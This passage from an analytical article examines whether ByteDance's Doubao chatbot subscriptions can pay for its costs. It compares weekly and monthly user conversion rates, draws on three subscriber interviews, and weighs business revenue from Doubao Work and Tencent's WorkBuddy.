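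Applying ChatGPT's percentage of paying users to Doubao is misleading, because OpenAI's figure uses weekly users and QuestMobile's figure for Doubao uses monthly users. Someone who opens a chatbot only once in a month counts as a monthly user but appears in only one weekly total. A monthly total is therefore larger than a typical weekly one, so the same number of payers makes up a smaller share of it.

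Doubao had more than 200 million daily users in September, IT之家 reported, but its weekly figure isn't public. If Doubao had 280 million weekly users, ChatGPT's early rate of 6.1 per cent would give it 17 million payers, or 4.5 per cent of its monthly users in June. Mistakenly applying that weekly rate to the monthly figure would give 23 million payers and add more than 400 million yuan a month to the forecast.

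QuestMobile's ranking counts only mobile app users, not people on websites or desktop programs, according to CIW's *China's AI app market has one leader and one stalled challenger*. A subscriber who uses Doubao only on a computer would count as a payer but not as a user, which would make the conversion rate look slightly too high.

If 17 million people paid for the standard plan, ByteDance would take in about 1.16 billion yuan a month, before store fees and the cost of the subscribers' own tasks. That is somewhat more than the 990 million yuan Doubao may cost a month, so standard subscriptions would need to be roughly as successful as ChatGPT's to pay for the whole chatbot. OpenAI took three years to reach that level, in markets where people are generally more willing to pay, and it offered a cheaper plan than any of Doubao's.

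### Three early subscribers

In July TMTPost interviewed three people who had bought the professional edition, and gave them pseudonyms.

Qi Xuan, the blogger who reviews competitors' articles every two weeks, used to spend more than half a day doing this by hand. AI had already made it quicker, but she found the free version's analysis superficial. It also got stuck at busy times and kept reloading the same list of articles. After she subscribed, her standard allowance ran out after a few spreadsheets, and she was considering a more expensive plan.

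Xie Xiaoshu, who teaches chemistry at a private secondary school, subscribed in early July. He already used Doubao to prepare slides, mark homework and draft reassuring messages to parents, and he noticed little difference between the versions in basic work. He valued expert mode, which designed complete virtual experiments and explained abstract reactions vividly. He said the free version couldn't do this, but free users also have expert mode, with a smaller allowance. He may therefore have been paying partly for more use of a feature he could have tried before subscribing.

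Xiaoya, the online seller on the 200-yuan plan, tests new products every week as a second job. When she is busy, she sends Doubao the product information and her impressions, and it organises and drafts the review for her to check. Some of the extra 2,000 yuan a month that she credits to Doubao surely comes from her own testing.

All three had used Doubao or similar tools for work before they paid. This fits the idea that subscribers will come from people who already have a task in mind, but three interviews can't show how common such people are. The interviews also can't show whether subscribers renew, because the article appeared on 25 July, one day after the first monthly plans came up for renewal, and Xie had been subscribing for less than a month.

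Qi's experience suggests that ByteDance could measure how many people upgrade, wait or cancel when they reach their limit. An upgrade from standard to enhanced brings in 132 yuan more a month, so ByteDance could lose almost two standard subscribers for each upgrade without losing income. It would still be worse off if the subscribers who left had cost little to serve and those who upgraded used everything they paid for.

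### What ByteDance said it was aiming for

According to 36Kr's source, ByteDance would not judge Doubao by its share of paying users in 2026 and did not expect returns until 2027. A low conversion rate in the first six months would therefore not count as a failure.

ByteDance does seem to have cared about the income. TMTPost cites a report that making Doubao better at earning money, mainly through productivity tools, was one of four important themes in ByteDance's AI work for 2026. DoNews went further and wrote that Doubao had to meet its own commercial targets. The accounts are compatible if managers had a target for something other than the share of users who pay, such as total income or the use of office tasks, but nobody has published one.

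In its launch analysis, Huxiu describes the consumer plans mainly as a way for ByteDance to improve its agents, which it could then sell to businesses. Huxiu had argued earlier that charging would also show which of Doubao's 345 million users have a steady need for advanced features. ByteDance gets both benefits even if few users subscribe. A subscriber who runs demanding tasks every week shows ByteDance where the agent fails and pays for some of the computing.

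These aims make the result hard to judge, because almost any outcome can count as learning. A company in ByteDance's position would do better to write down beforehand what would make it change the plans. For example, it could decide to revise the standard plan if fewer than 80 per cent of subscribers renewed each month, or if serving the average subscriber cost more than the company kept from the fee after app store charges.

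In September ByteDance moved some of the staff who worked on ordinary conversations to its shopping and Doubao Work teams. IT之家 reported that Doubao's head of public relations, Liu Xing, denied reports of large job cuts and said the change affected 11 people, three of whom left, in a team of fewer than 50. LatePost wrote at the time that chat products were beginning to look limited as a source of income. Moving so few people is weak evidence of a change in strategy, but the move is consistent with the launch of Doubao Work a month earlier.

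### The income from office products

ByteDance has published much better figures for Doubao Work. On 18 November, when the product was less than three months old, the company announced more than 8 million daily users and more than 2 billion yuan in annual recurring revenue from business customers (李, 2026, *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元*).

To earn 2 billion yuan a year from Doubao's consumer plans, ByteDance would need about 2.45 million people paying 68 yuan every month, or 0.64 per cent of Doubao's monthly users in June, which is within Morgan Stanley's range. Companies had therefore agreed within three months to pay as much as a moderately successful consumer subscription might bring in.

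According to the announcement, the figure covers only business customers, so none of that money comes from the consumer subscriptions. It is also a yearly rate rather than money received. A one-year contract signed in November would immediately add its full value to the rate, although ByteDance would have provided only a few days of service. It isn't clear how much of the revenue came from new customers and how much from companies that already paid for Feishu or another ByteDance product.

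The 8 million daily users can't be used as the number of payers either, because they include people who pay nothing. Dividing 2 billion yuan by 8 million gives 250 yuan a year, but this is not the income per payer. The 2 billion yuan comes from businesses, while the 8 million users also include individuals on free trials and people relying on their daily sign-in credits.

Tencent's rival product, WorkBuddy, had more than 10 million daily users in early November and annualised revenue of more than $500 million, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge*. Tencent annualised its latest seven days of sales, which must have been about $9.6 million. A seven-day figure is up to date but sensitive to promotions. If that week's sales included the full price of yearly plans, multiplying them by 52 would greatly exaggerate annual income.

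WorkBuddy's revenue is weak evidence about Doubao's consumer plans because it comes from another company's office product, and the total doesn't separate individuals from businesses. It does make it more plausible that Chinese customers will pay for AI that does office work. The research firm iiMedia, cited by Yicai Global, says that such assistants mainly attract individuals, though it sees businesses as another source of growth. But Doubao's own history shows that attracting individuals doesn't necessarily mean they will pay.

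Fast-growing revenue also doesn't prove that the work is profitable. Tencent's WorkBuddy was using more than 100 trillion tokens a day. At $500 million a year, it would earn roughly 9 million yuan a day, or about 0.09 yuan per million tokens. Volcano Engine charges 0.8 yuan per million tokens just for input to the old Doubao 1.6. Reusing stored text may make WorkBuddy's tokens much cheaper than that, and Tencent doesn't pay itself list prices for its own models, but a large share of the work is probably free to users. ByteDance would have to publish Doubao Work's costs as well as its revenue before anyone could tell whether its business customers help pay for the free chatbot.
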